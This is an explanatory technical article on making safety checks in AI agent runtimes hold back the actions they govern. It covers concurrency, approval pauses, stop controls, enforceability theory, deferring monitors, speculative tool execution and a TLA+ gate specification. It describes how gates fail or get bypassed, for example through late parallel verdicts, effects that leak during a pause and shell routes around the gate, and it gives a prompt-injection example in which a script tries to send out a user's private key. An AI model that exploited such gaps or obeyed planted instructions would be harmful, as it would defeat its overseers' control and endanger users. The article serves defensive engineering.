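# Verifying that safety checks in agent software run before the actions they govern

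## What it means for a safety check to gate an action

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents answer customers, edit code, send e-mail and issue payments. Because nobody can take back a delivered e-mail or be sure of recovering a payment, developers add safety checks, such as a filter that compares a request with company policy, a prompt that asks a person for approval, or a button that stops the run. A check protects against a harmful action only if the action waits for the check's result. Agent software is concurrent, meaning that it does many things at once, so a check can be switched on and reach the right decision but still finish after the payment has gone out. Computer scientists have worked on this kind of problem in operating systems and other concurrent programs since the 1970s.

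### The agent loop

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) treats an agent as a model that proposes actions and a harness that executes them. The harness, or agent runtime, is an ordinary program that also stores the state of the work and recovers from failures.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the model and the runtime take turns in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The runtime builds a prompt from the user's request and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the runtime to perform an operation such as running a shell command. If the model returns a tool call, the runtime performs the operation, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle ends when the model returns a message without a tool call.

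The model only emits text. A payment happens when the runtime treats that text as a request and calls a payment service. An *effect* is any change outside the agent program that others can observe, such as a payment or a deleted record. Ordinary code runs between the model's text and the effect, and a check can go in that code.

When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, the runtime decides whether to run them in sequence or concurrently, so the same model output can run in a fixed order in one runtime but not in another. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the company's development kit can run read-only tools concurrently but runs tools that modify state, such as file edits and shell commands, one after another. Custom tools also run in sequence unless their developer marks them as read-only, so a wrong label could let a state-changing tool run concurrently with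 others. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, defaults to one call at a time and warns that a higher limit can cause race conditions, which are faults that appear only under some orders of execution. Strands Agents, another development kit, runs all the calls in a turn concurrently by default.

### Tasks, waiting and threads

A runtime spends much of its time waiting for replies from models, web services and people. Asynchronous code lets it do other work while it waits. Python's standard library for asynchronous code, asyncio, is built around an *event loop*, which holds jobs and runs them one at a time. According to Python's *A Conceptual Overview of asyncio*, a job keeps control until it pauses or finishes, and then the loop picks another. A *task* is a piece of work the program has handed to the loop, and the keyword `await` marks a point where code may pause until something else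 has finished.

The event loop never interrupts a task between two pauses. If a refund function reads a verdict and pays without pausing in between, no other task on the loop can run between those steps. If the function does pause there, perhaps to write a log entry over the network, any other task may run. The `await` keyword does not always cause a pause. Awaiting a task hands control back to the loop, but awaiting a coroutine (the body of an asynchronous function, not yet wrapped in a task) works like an ordinary function call and hands control back only if something inside the coroutine pauses. A programmer who reads only one function can therefore easily misjudge which orders of execution are possible.

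A single line of code can determine whether a program waits for a safety check or only starts it. `asyncio.create_task(check())` schedules the check and continues, while `await check()` pauses the surrounding code until the check finishes. A program can also run a check and a payment concurrently with the `gather` function. Python's *Coroutines and Tasks* explains that, by default, if one of the gathered tasks fails, the caller receives the error at once and the others keep running. A check that reports a violation by raising an error would therefore not stop the payment. A newer construct, the task group, cancels the remaining tasks when one fails.

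Cancelling an asyncio task only requests that it stop. At the next opportunity, asyncio raises an error inside the task. The task can clean up before it stops, or it can suppress the error and keep running, although Python's documentation discourages this.

Tools that run on worker threads are harder to stop. Some tools use blocking functions, which would freeze the event loop while they wait, so runtimes run them on a separate thread. Once a thread has begun a call, the standard interface has no way to cancel it, and the `cancel` method in Python's *concurrent.futures* returns `False`. Cancelling a task that is waiting for such a thread ends the wait but leaves the thread running, so if the thread's job is to send a payment, the payment still goes out. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026), a study of stop controls in six agent frameworks, found that purely asynchronous Python tools cancelled cleanly,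 while the same tool logic on a worker thread had effects after the stop. A runtime that keeps its tools in separate processes can kill them, but it can't recall requests they have already sent.

### One refund in ten orders

Suppose a customer-service agent has decided to refund an order. A policy check starts (S), waits for an answer from a policy service (W), and records a verdict (V). The refund task receives the plan from the model (R) and pays (P). Each task runs its own steps in order, but those steps can fall anywhere among the other task's steps. An *interleaving*, or schedule, is one order of all five steps. Choosing which two of the five places belong to the refund fixes the whole order, so there are 5!/(2! × 3!) = 10 interleavings.

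| What comes first | Interleavings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Payment before verdict | RPSWV, RSPWV, RSWPV, SRPWV, SRWPV, SWRPV | 6 |
| Verdict before payment | RSWVP, SRWVP, SWRVP, SWVRP | 4 |

These counts don't measure how often each order occurs. If the policy service usually answers in a twentieth of a second and the payment code needs a full second to start, the six bad orders may never appear in testing but still appear when the policy service is slow.

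Making the payment step wait until the check has recorded its verdict removes all six bad orders and keeps the four safe ones. The refund task can still receive its plan at any point, so the two tasks overlap everywhere except at the payment. Requiring only that the check start before the payment removes one order, RPSWV, and leaves nine, of which five are bad. Requiring the check to start before the refund task receives its plan leaves six orders, and in three of those the payment still comes before the verdict.

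The safety check must finish before the payment step, and its result must determine whether the payment proceeds. Code that waits for the check and then pays regardless of the result runs the steps in the right order but provides no protection.

### Monitors, head starts and gates

A *monitor* observes actions and judges them. It is a *gate* only if each action runs only after the monitor approves it. An intermediate arrangement, which can look reassuring in a diagram, starts the check before the action but does not make the action wait for the result.

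OpenAI's kit for building agents includes checks that can run before, alongside or after a tool call. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a tool guardrail on the output side runs after the tool has executed and can replace the tool's output with a rejection message. It is too late to gate the tool's effects, but it does gate the delivery of the result to the model, so whether a check is a gate depends on the effect in question. Input guardrails, which inspect the user's request, start alongside the model and tool calls by default, and OpenAI warns that tools may already have run when such a guardrail triggers. If a developer turns off this parallel mode, the guardrail must finish before the model starts.

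Checks run in parallel by default for speed. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends blocking checks where starting the agent is too costly or risky, and parallel checks where low latency matters more than avoiding speculative work. Running checks in parallel seems reasonable for an agent that only answers questions, because a late verdict just wastes some computation. With the refund agent, the money has already been paid by the time a late verdict arrives.

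Human approval in the same kit works as a gate. When a tool call needs review, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool and returns a state that the application can store. The application approves or rejects the call and resumes the run from that state. This holds back the call under review, but not necessarily the other calls in the same turn. Khan found some frameworks in which those calls do not wait.

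A gate also needs a rule for when the check returns no verdict. A gate *fails closed* if it refuses the action when the check is broken or unavailable, and *fails open* if it allows the action. For cybersecurity agents, OpenAI advises failing closed when a review times out. If a check fails open after five seconds but takes six to reach a verdict, the action starts before the verdict arrives, and the check has only delayed it.

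### When an effect happens, and by which routes

To claim that a verdict came before a payment, we have to define when the payment happens. Khan places it at the *commit point*, after which the tool can no longer withdraw the effect by itself. For an e-mail, this is the handover for delivery, and for a card payment, it is the request that captures the money. Computing the amount and submitting the request to a gate both come before the commit point. An operator may be able to repair some effects afterwards, for instance by charging the customer again, but that repair is a further effect with its own commit point.

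Waiting at the payment step helps only if that step is the only way to pay. Suppose the refund agent also has a shell tool, and someone has left the payment service's key on the same machine. One shell command can then pay the customer without running the policy check, and the four safe orders no longer matter. *Complete mediation* rules this out by requiring every route to a governed effect to pass through the gate. The term comes from computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, lists it among eight design principles and states it as "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

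In the same tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder explain that ordinary testing is bad at finding unwanted access paths because normal use does not try them. They conclude that protection mechanisms should be small enough for people to inspect line by line, and that systems should refuse access unless it is explicitly permitted.

### Safety, liveness and the barrier contract

Theorists divide claims about concurrent programs into safety properties and liveness properties. A *safety property* is a claim that something bad never happens, such as "No refund goes out before an approving verdict." A *liveness property* is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "Every refund request eventually gets a verdict."

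Alpern and Schneider (1985) defined the distinction precisely in *Defining Liveness*. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of program states and a property P as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if all its executions are in the set. In the definitions below, σ is an execution, σᵢ is its first i states, α is any finite beginning, and β is any infinite continuation.

- P is a safety property if, for every σ outside P, there is an i such that σᵢβ is outside P for every β.
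- P is a liveness property if, for every α, there is a β such that αβ is in P.

A violation of a safety property occurs at an identifiable point and no later event can undo it, so one finite recording of a run is enough to show that the property fails. No finite recording can refute a liveness property, because the required event might still happen. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In "the agent holds the refund until a manager decides, and the manager does decide", the first clause is the safety property and the second is the liveness property. Both matter in practice because, as the newsletter Computer Things points out, a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, and a gate that refuses every refund forever would also count as safe.

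Khan formalizes what people expect of a stop control as the *barrier contract*, which has four clauses evaluated at the commit point.

| Clause | Requirement | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | No gated effect of the run executes between the approval pause and the decision | The manager is still reading the request, and no money has moved |
| Rejection | A rejected effect never executes | The manager clicks "reject", and the customer receives nothing |
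| Resume | Each effect executes at most once, even if the run pauses and resumes | The agent restarts after approval, and the customer receives one refund, not two |
| Stop | After the caller has observed a cancellation or timeout, no further effect of the run lands | The screen shows "cancelled", and no refund arrives a minute later |

The pause clause covers the whole run, not only the tool call that triggered the prompt. A run can break it without breaking the rejection clause, for example if a refund goes out during the pause and the manager then approves it. Nobody was harmed in that case, but the manager's decision had no effect on the outcome. The stop clause takes effect when the caller observes the stop, so a payment that lands after someone presses the button but before the runtime confirms the cancellation does not break it.

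Because all four clauses are safety properties, a single recorded run can show a violation. Khan deliberately left out liveness, so the contract does not require anyone to decide a held request.

Khan partly accepts that no framework promised that a safety check would hold back the action it governs, describing the contract as implied by the controls' names and documentation, and the problem as a mismatch with operators' expectations rather than a bug. An operator who requires approval before a refund has no view on event loops and only wants the refund to wait. I don't think meeting that expectation defeats the purpose of running independent branches concurrently, since in the ten orders the gate constrains one step out of five.

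### A correct verdict and a timely one

Evidence that a check decides correctly is not evidence that its decision takes effect in time, or vice versa. Suppose a policy check recognises 99 of every 100 fraudulent refunds, but in half of all runs, fraudulent or not, the payment goes through before the check returns its verdict. The check then prevents about 50 of the 100. Making it recognise every fraudulent refund would prevent only half a refund more per hundred on average, while making the payment wait for the verdict would prevent 49 or 50 more.

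The two questions also call for different tests. Measuring judgement requires realistic requests with known right answers, while timing can be measured by replacing the check with a stub that always refuses and seeing whether any refund still goes out. Khan tested the frameworks' stop controls without a model, reasoning that the behaviour belongs to the framework's control flow and a model would only add randomness. However, a gate with flawless timing enforces a bad approval as reliably as a good one, and Khan lists the quality of the human decision among the things that the barrier contract does not address.

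## What a gate can and cannot enforce in theory

Some requirements are impossible for any gate to enforce. A gate that keeps a running total can enforce "never refund more than $500 a day to one customer", but it cannot enforce "every refund is eventually confirmed" if it has to allow or refuse each payment immediately. What a gate can enforce depends mostly on what it may do with an action, especially whether it may hold the action and decide later.

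### Monitors that can only stop a program

Gates descend from the *reference monitor*, which security researchers trace to a 1972 report by James Anderson. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) restates its three requirements: the monitor must be tamper-proof, always invoked (what the previous section called complete mediation), and small enough for people to validate. These requirements describe a trustworthy monitor but don't specify which policies it can enforce.

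*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to violate the policy. Such a monitor observes only one execution, so the policy must accept or reject each execution without reference to others. This rules out a policy against leaking a secret into an output, for instance, because whether the secret leaks depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. The monitor must also stop the program as soon as a partial execution is unacceptable, because the program might halt before a later step corrects the problem. Finally, it must be able to reject a bad execution after finitely many steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

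Schneider's example is a policy that forbids sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to the second state, which has no transition for a send, so an attempt to send ends the program. A similar two-state monitor would keep a support agent from e-mailing outsiders after it opens the customer database. Somebody still has to list every operation that counts as sending, and Schneider warns that a system may contain many of them, some well hidden.

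The converse of the result fails, because some safety properties can't be enforced by a monitor. "Nobody waits more than 60 seconds for the printer" is a safety property, since the 61st second is an identifiable bad event, but a monitor can't stop time from passing. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program, because a halted program takes no steps. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined the theory by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

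All four clauses of the barrier contract are safety properties, so Schneider's theorem does not rule out enforcing them, but the stop clause also requires control that the gate may not have. Suppose the gate releases a payment, the operator's screen then shows "cancelled", and the tool sends the request only after that. The gate decided correctly at the time but can no longer intervene. To satisfy the clause, the runtime would have to wait until every released effect has completed or failed before reporting that the run has stopped.

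### Monitors that can hold an action back

A monitor that halts every program immediately would satisfy most safety policies, so a useful theory must also account for how much the monitor interferes with programs. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls a monitor an effective enforcer if it is both sound and transparent. A monitor is *sound* if the actions that reach the outside world always obey the policy, and *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of every execution that already obeyed the policy.

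A truncation automaton is a monitor that either accepts the program's next action or halts the program, as in Schneider's model. An edit automaton can also suppress and insert actions, so it can buffer an action and emit it later. If a policy requires a confirmation after every payment, the edit automaton withholds the payment and lets the program continue. It emits the payment and then the confirmation only if the confirmation comes, so an unconfirmed payment never happens.

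This extra power lets edit automata enforce more than safety properties. Ligatti and colleagues prove that they can enforce any reasonable *infinite renewal property*, which an infinite execution satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. The automaton buffers actions while the execution is in violation and releases them each time it becomes valid again. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither. The only safety property that a computer can check but no monitor can enforce is the one that treats everything as a violation, even doing nothing.

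The construction assumes that the program can continue without the withheld action. But an agent that has asked for a payment may need the transaction number before it can write the confirmation. If the monitor withholds the payment until it sees the confirmation, neither can proceed. Ligatti and colleagues mention a stricter notion, *precise enforcement*, under which the monitor must accept actions in lockstep with the program, but set it aside as a poor match for soundness and transparency. Lockstep is the realistic case for an agent that needs each result before its next step.

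### The theorem for tool-using agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies a gate of this kind. Before each tool call takes effect, the gate checks the effects so far and the proposed action, then allows the action, blocks it or substitutes another. It can also query a fixed set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether an e-mail contains personal data. The theorem assumes that the answers are right. If they can be wrong, the guarantee becomes a trade-off between missed violations and wrongful blocks. The paper uses a strict form of transparency, which requires that if the proposed actions comply with the policy, the gate lets each one through unchanged as soon as the agent proposes it.

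A finite history is *good* if some continuation of it satisfies the policy. According to Ray's Theorem 1, a deterministic gate can enforce a nonempty policy P if and only if P is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognise the good histories. This memory consists of a finite set of control states, a fixed number of registers for data, and counters attached to keys. For the daily refund limit, the gate keeps one counter for each customer and day, and allows a refund of v dollars only if the amount already refunded plus v is within the limit. The gate must get the day from a trusted clock.

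One direction of the proof constructs the gate, which runs a recogniser of good histories alongside the agent. If the proposed action leads to another good history, the gate allows it and updates the recogniser. Otherwise, the gate blocks the action and leaves the recogniser's state unchanged. The committed history is therefore always good, so the gate is sound. The gate is also transparent, because it blocks nothing if the agent's proposals comply with the policy throughout.

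For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces P although P is not a safety property.

1. Some infinite history x = x₁x₂x₃… then violates P even though every finite beginning of x has a compliant continuation.
2. For each t, choose a compliant history z⁽ᵗ⁾ that agrees with x for the first t actions.
3. If the agent proposes the actions of z⁽ᵗ⁾, transparency forces the gate to allow all of them, including the t-th, which is xₜ.
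4. If the agent proposes the actions of x instead, the gate faces exactly the same history and proposal at step t. It is deterministic, so it allows xₜ again.
5. This holds for every t, so the gate lets the whole of x through, and x violates P.

The contradiction in the last step depends on the definition of soundness from Ligatti and colleagues, which requires the entire output to obey the policy. Ray's written definition requires only that every finite part of the committed history can still be repaired. This is true of x, so a gate that allowed everything would satisfy the definition. Using the stronger definition fixes the argument.

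The gate's memory can recognise good histories because the gate itself can serve as the recogniser. We feed it a finite history and reject the history at the first action the gate does not allow. Transparency guarantees that the gate allows every good history, and soundness guarantees that it refuses the first action that makes a history irreparable.

Ray's Proposition 1 applies this to "every payment is eventually confirmed". Suppose one agent pays and then confirms, while another pays and then looks up orders forever. When either agent proposes the payment, the gate has the same information. It must allow the payment because the first agent will confirm it, but it then has no way to make the second agent confirm. An edit automaton avoids this problem by withholding the payment until the agent proposes the confirmation. Ray attributes the difference to irreversibility, which is only partly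 right, because a monitor can withhold even an irreversible payment that hasn't been sent. The gate cannot do this because it must answer before the agent makes its next proposal.

A developer who wants this policy can usually find a safety property close to it. A gate can enforce "no payment before its confirmation", which requires confirmation first. It can also enforce "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed", which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed at any time.

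Letting the gate substitute actions doesn't enlarge the class of policies it can enforce, since a transparent gate must not rewrite a compliant history. Randomness doesn't help either, because the gate would have to allow each step of x with probability one and would therefore allow all of x with probability one.

Enforcing a policy step by step can be much easier than analysing it in advance. Ray shows that if a policy language has two counters that rules can decrease and test for zero, no program can decide in general whether a given policy would ever block anything, because two such counters are enough to simulate any computer. The question is decidable, although it may take a lot of computation, for a restricted language whose counters only grow and whose rules compare each counter with a constant. The restricted language can express spending limits and "send nothing after the user revokes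 access", so developers can check such policies for rules that never fire.

The theorem treats a block as if nothing had happened. In practice, the agent notices the refusal, loses time and may try something else. Soundness still holds because it covers every possible stream of proposals, including those in which the agent reacts to blocks. It does not cover how much useful work the agent still gets done.

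### When branches run at the same time

Ray's gate receives one proposal at a time, but many runtimes execute several tool calls from one turn concurrently. Khan's result for the concurrent case, the *barrier trichotomy*, rests on two assumptions. The first is that branches of the same step can run concurrently and commit their effects independently. The second is that an approval request suspends only its own branch, and the decision can't arrive until the step has returned control to a caller that can deliver it.

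Take a step with a refund in one branch and, in the other, an e-mail telling the customer that the refund is on its way. A manager must approve the refund, and the operator wants the e-mail to wait as well. Khan proves that at least one of three things must then be true:

- *Serialisation*: the step's own schedule keeps the e-mail back until the manager has decided, so branches with effects no longer run concurrently.
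- *Leak*: the e-mail goes out during the pause.
- *Mediated admission*: a component outside the step's schedule stops the e-mail at its commit point and releases it only after a verdict.

The proof considers two cases. If nothing delays the e-mail until the decision, it leaks. If something does, it is either the step's schedule or a component outside it. This is close to being true by definition, and Khan presents it as a map of the possible designs, not as a deep impossibility result. It is still a useful argument against the tempting plan of keeping the branches concurrent and relying on the scheduler that runs them to enforce the pause.

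Both assumptions can fail in real systems. OpenHands and Anthropic's kit run calls in sequence by default, which avoids the concurrency that Khan assumes. But running calls in sequence isn't enough by itself, because a runtime that sets the suspended refund aside and moves on to the next call will still send the e-mail during the pause. The assumption about approvals fails if a request for approval suspends the whole run, which removes the problem. It also fails if the manager can answer while the step is still running, for example at a terminal prompt. In that case, the e-mail may still go out first, depending on how quickly the manager answers.

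Khan also tested the prediction on Temporal, a workflow engine that records completed operations so that a restarted workflow doesn't have to repeat them. Temporal's documentation doesn't guarantee that waiting for approval in one branch pauses the others, so a leak there wouldn't violate a documented guarantee. Khan put an approval wait and an operation with an effect in parallel branches, and the effect committed while the workflow's status was still awaiting a decision. Temporal's records did prevent duplicate effects after a restart. When Khan wrapped the same operation in an external gate, the gate held the effect, and a rejection prevented it.

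The admission point can be inside the framework or outside it. If a framework's developers built one into the place where tools perform their effects, users would get it without further work, but every framework in a deployment would need its own version, maintained across releases. Khan's gate, SoundGate, is a separate program that the operator can put in front of any framework's tools. It protects only the effects that go through it, and complete mediation, which means routing every effect through the gate, is hard in practice.

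Khan argues that effects can escape the framework's pause without escaping an external gate, because the two controls act at different layers. The pause is a decision by the scheduler, which may run another branch regardless. The gate's wrapper is inside the tool, where the line that sends the e-mail comes after the line that waits for release. A wrapped tool therefore can't send the e-mail before release, whatever order the scheduler picks.

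SoundGate's admission rule holds any effect that the developer has marked as needing approval. It releases any other effect unless the run has been cancelled or the effect is a duplicate or has already been rejected. The rule does not depend on whether another branch is waiting for a manager. In the example, an unmarked e-mail would therefore go out during the pause, so the developer has to mark the e-mail as well as the refund.

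### Letting the agent run ahead of the decision

A gate can hold an effect without stopping the agent. Hempel and colleagues built Kairos, a monitor at the boundary of the virtual machine in which an agent runs. It can release, refuse or defer an effect. After a deferral, the agent continues on provisional results while the monitor collects more evidence before deciding. In their example, a set-up guide from the web tells a coding agent to install a script that runs at every commit. Many legitimate projects do the same, so the monitor defers the write. When the agent makes a commit, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to a stranger. The monitor refuses that request and discards the script, which never reached the real repository.

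How far this works depends on what the agent needs back from the effect.

| Kind of effect | What Kairos does during the deferral | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Change to a file | Applies the change to a private copy | The changed file |
| Request whose reply the agent can do without | Keeps the request at the boundary | A stand-in reply |
| Request whose reply the agent needs | Cannot defer it, and decides before sending | The real reply or a refusal |

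For the effects in the first two rows, Kairos has the power of an edit automaton. For those in the last row, it has to answer at once, like Ray's gate. The prototype sorts web requests by type. It assumes that the agent needs the reply to a request that fetches data, but not the reply to one that changes something. This rule is rough, because a payment request changes something and its reply may contain the transaction number that the agent needs next.

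After Kairos defers an effect, the agent's later actions may depend on a stand-in reply, so Kairos groups their effects with the deferred one and resolves them together. It must resolve the group before anything based on that reply leaves the machine. If it refuses the group, it can discard the private files and unsent requests, but it can't remove the apparent success from the agent's memory, so it has to tell the agent that the effect never took place. The prototype keeps only one group open at a time, so it must decide on that group when another effect needs to be held.

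Mediation adds little delay, about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.15 milliseconds per web request. The language model that judges deferred effects increases token use by 17.7% in ordinary runs and 33.6% in runs under attack. Unfinished work is the bigger drawback. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, those that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

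Agents complete fewer tasks when the monitor refuses everything uncertain. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads, Kairos completed 85.1% of the tasks when no attack was present. The figure fell to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security, when deferral and the judging model were switched off and the monitor refused every effect its rules could not approve. These benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so Hempel and colleagues tested the decision logic through an adapter and measured the delays of the real file and network channels separately. The task results therefore don't show how well agents cope with stand-in replies from real services.

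### Running tools before the model has asked for them

To save time, some systems guess the next tool call and start it while the model is still writing, then keep the result if the guess was right. If the guess was wrong, the model's choice of action comes too late to prevent the call, so a wrongly guessed bank transfer moves money without anyone having requested it.

In *SPECMEM*, Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let a system draft any call in advance but execute early only those that the tool's developer has marked as safe. They point out that idempotency, which means that repeating a call has the same result as making it once, is the wrong test of whether a call is safe to execute early. Deleting a file twice leaves the same state as deleting it once, but if it is the wrong file, the first deletion already does the damage.

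One simulation used streams of 400 calls to 21 tools, 14 of which had effects that made them unsafe to run early. The system guessed that each user would repeat the last call to the same tool, which was wrong whenever the user wanted a different target. Running every guess produced 124 wrong irreversible actions per stream. Running unsafe tools only when the guess closely resembled the current request still produced 40. In a separate test on recorded requests, some wrong guesses had similarity scores as high as 0.9995, so no threshold chosen in advance could reliably exclude them.

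Making every unsafe tool call wait for the model reduced the number of unsafe calls that ran early to zero, by definition. The more informative result is that about 41 correct guesses per stream had to wait, while about 214 safe calls still ran early. The rule also depends on correct labels, like the read-only labels in Anthropic's kit. Song and colleagues accept as safe any effect that the system can later compensate for, which seems too generous for an agent that deals with the public, because refunding a customer doesn't change the fact that they were charged by mistake.

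*AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo et al., 2026) makes more tools eligible by running each guessed action in an isolated copy of the agent's environment. The system adopts the result only if the model then requests the identical action and the copy started from the state the real environment is in at that point. Otherwise it discards the copy and runs the requested action normally. In replays of recorded coding tasks, this reduced average total time by 11.8% with a slow model and 32.5% with a very fast one, for which waiting on tools makes up more of the total.

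The comparison of states covers only the file system, and the method excludes inputs and effects outside it. Without that exclusion, a command that reads a live exchange rate could pass both checks and still return a stale answer, because the rate can change while the files stay the same. Actions whose effects the system can't isolate are not eligible for early execution. For example, a refund through an outside payment service can't be tried on a copy first, so it has to wait until the model has requested it and the gate has released it.

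## Specifying a gate and checking its design exhaustively

A gate needs little code, but requests, decisions and cancellations can reach it in many orders, and a designer can easily overlook one. If the designer writes the gate's rules in a formal language, a program can try every order for small cases, and a proof can sometimes cover the larger ones.

### An ordering rule in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* adds words about time to ordinary logic. Its past-time operators refer only to what has happened so far, which suits a gate, because a gate must decide before it knows what comes next. Take the rule "if a refund runs, an approval of that refund came earlier and was not revoked". For a refund x, we can write it as

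always ( refund(x) → ( ¬revoke(x) *since* approve(x) ) )

The arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". "A *since* B" is true at a given step if B happened at that step or an earlier one and A has been true at every step after it.

A monitor can evaluate this rule without storing the history. Let vᵢ be the value of the *since* part after step i, with v₀ false. Then vᵢ is true if step i approves x, or if vᵢ₋₁ was true and step i does not revoke x. The monitor therefore keeps one bit per refund, updates it at each step and reads it whenever the agent requests the refund.

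| Step | Event | Bit | Monitor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests refund A | false | Refuse |
| 2 | Manager approves refund A | true | |
| 3 | Agent looks up an address | true | |
| 4 | Agent requests refund A | true | Allow |
| 5 | Agent requests refund A again | true | Allow |
| 6 | Manager revokes the approval | false | |
| 7 | Agent requests refund A | false | Refuse |

At step 5 the customer receives a second refund. The formula faithfully translates the English rule, but the rule doesn't cover duplicates.

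The refusal at step 1 must not block the legitimate request at step 4. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates attempts from completed effects for this reason. A monitor that checks whether the agent has ever requested an unapproved refund reports a violation from step 1 onwards, because blocking the request doesn't erase the attempt. That is useful for an audit, but a gate should check only whether the current request is permissible.

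The monitor also needs a separate bit for each refund. Ferrando tested a rule that an agent may send a report about an incident only after someone has approved that incident's report. The gate blocked all six unsafe requests and allowed both safe ones. When Ferrando removed the incident identifier from the monitor's input, an approval for incident A also let through a report on incident B. In another variant, the monitor received only the reporting tool's events, without the approvals, and blocked both safe reports.

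Another of Ferrando's rules allows a destructive repair only if an approval occurred within the last six steps and a checkpoint within the last three. Ferrando compared the monitor for this rule with an independent evaluator on all 1,554 sequences of up to four events, drawn from six kinds of event, and the two agreed on all 5,910 verdicts. This exhaustive search never tested a stale approval, because four events are too few for an approval to expire, so Ferrando also had to test 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages around the two limits.

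Somebody must also translate the original requirement correctly, because a monitor will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. Planning languages differ from temporal logic, so these figures are only suggestive for ordering rules.

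### A gate written in TLA+

To rule out the second refund, the gate must record what it has released. TLA+ is a specification language that engineers use for concurrent and distributed systems. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a TLA+ model describes a system by its variables, an initial condition and a *next-state relation*, which lists every step the system can take. An *invariant* is a statement that must be true in every state the system can reach.

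The specification below describes a simplified gate based on Khan's SoundGate. It identifies an effect by a pair (r, k), where r is the run and k is an *idempotency key*, an identifier that stays the same when the runtime retries the effect. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, and variables that a step doesn't mention keep their values.

```
Init:     held = released = rejected = cancelled = closed = ∅

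Submit(r, k, gated):
          r ∉ cancelled ∪ closed
      and (r, k) ∉ released
      and (r, k) ∉ rejected
      and if gated or (r, k) ∈ held
             then held′ = held ∪ {(r, k)}
             else released′ = released ∪ {(r, k)}

Decide(r, k, approved):
          (r, k) ∈ held
      and held′ = held − {(r, k)}
      and if approved
             then released′ = released ∪ {(r, k)}
             else rejected′ = rejected ∪ {(r, k)}

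Cancel(r): cancelled′ = cancelled ∪ {r}, and held′ drops r's effects
Close(r):  closed′ = closed ∪ {r}, and held′, released′ and
           rejected′ all drop r's effects

Next:     any one of these steps, for any r and k

Invariant:
    (1)   released ∩ rejected = ∅
    (2)   held ∩ (released ∪ rejected) = ∅
    (3)   if r ∈ closed, then held, released and rejected
          contain none of r's effects
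```

Submit follows SoundGate's admission order. The gate first checks for a cancelled or closed run, then for a duplicate, then for an earlier rejection, before it holds or releases the effect. The specification represents a refusal as a step that cannot happen, so nothing changes.

The first three tests all lead to a refusal, so their order affects only the reason the caller receives. They must come before the hold, though. Suppose a run restarts after a refund and submits the refund again. If the gate first checked whether the refund needs approval, it would hold the refund a second time, and a manager who approved it would pay the customer twice.

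When a run closes, the gate can free memory by deleting its records of the run's individual effects. It keeps only a record that the run has closed, which is enough to reject anything a leftover thread submits later.

### Two faulty versions

The condition "or (r, k) ∈ held" in Submit looks redundant. Without it, the following can happen.

| Step | Action | Held | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent submits the refund, marked as needing approval | refund | |
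| 2 | Agent submits the same refund without the mark | refund | refund |
| 3 | Manager approves the held refund | | refund, for the second time |

The state after step 2 violates line (2) of the invariant, so a search stops there, before the second payment. Randomised tests exposed this fault in SoundGate's code, and Khan fixed it by keeping a held effect on hold however often the agent resubmits it. The published pseudocode for the admission algorithm still lacks the extra condition this fix requires, although the accompanying text describes the fix.

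The second faulty version identifies effects by their key alone. Suppose a developer uses the key "refund" for every refund. Alice's run submits a $20 refund, and the gate holds it. Bob's run then submits a $900 refund, which replaces Alice's because the two have the same key. When the manager approves Alice's refund, the gate looks up "refund" and releases Bob's $900. If the gate identifies effects by the pair (r, k) instead, the two refunds have separate entries.

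None of the three lines of the invariant would catch this trace, because each state looks normal on its own. The specification would need another variable to record which refund the manager approved, and an invariant requiring every released refund that needed approval to appear in that record.

### Searching every state

TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, starts from the initial state and takes every possible step from each state it finds. It checks the invariant in each new state and finishes when no new states remain. If it finds a violation, it prints the steps that led to it. The model must be finite, so the user fixes the number of runs and keys. Khan completed the search at three sizes and found no violation in the final version.

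| Runs | Keys per run | Distinct states | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 729 | 27² |
| 3 | 3 | 804,357 | 93³ |
| 4 | 3 | 74,805,201 | 93⁴ |

We can reproduce these counts by hand from the simplified specification. In an active run, each key is in one of four conditions: unseen, held, released or rejected. Cancelling a run drops its held effects, which leaves three conditions per key. A closed run keeps no information about its keys, only whether it was cancelled, which adds two states. A run with n keys therefore has 4ⁿ + 3ⁿ + 2 states, which is 27 for two keys and 93 for three. The runs don't affect each other, so the total is this number raised to the power of the number of runs.

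Adding the fourth run therefore multiplied the number of states by 93 without adding any new situation within a run. Including several runs is still useful because it tests whether they are independent. They are not independent in the version that identifies effects by key alone.

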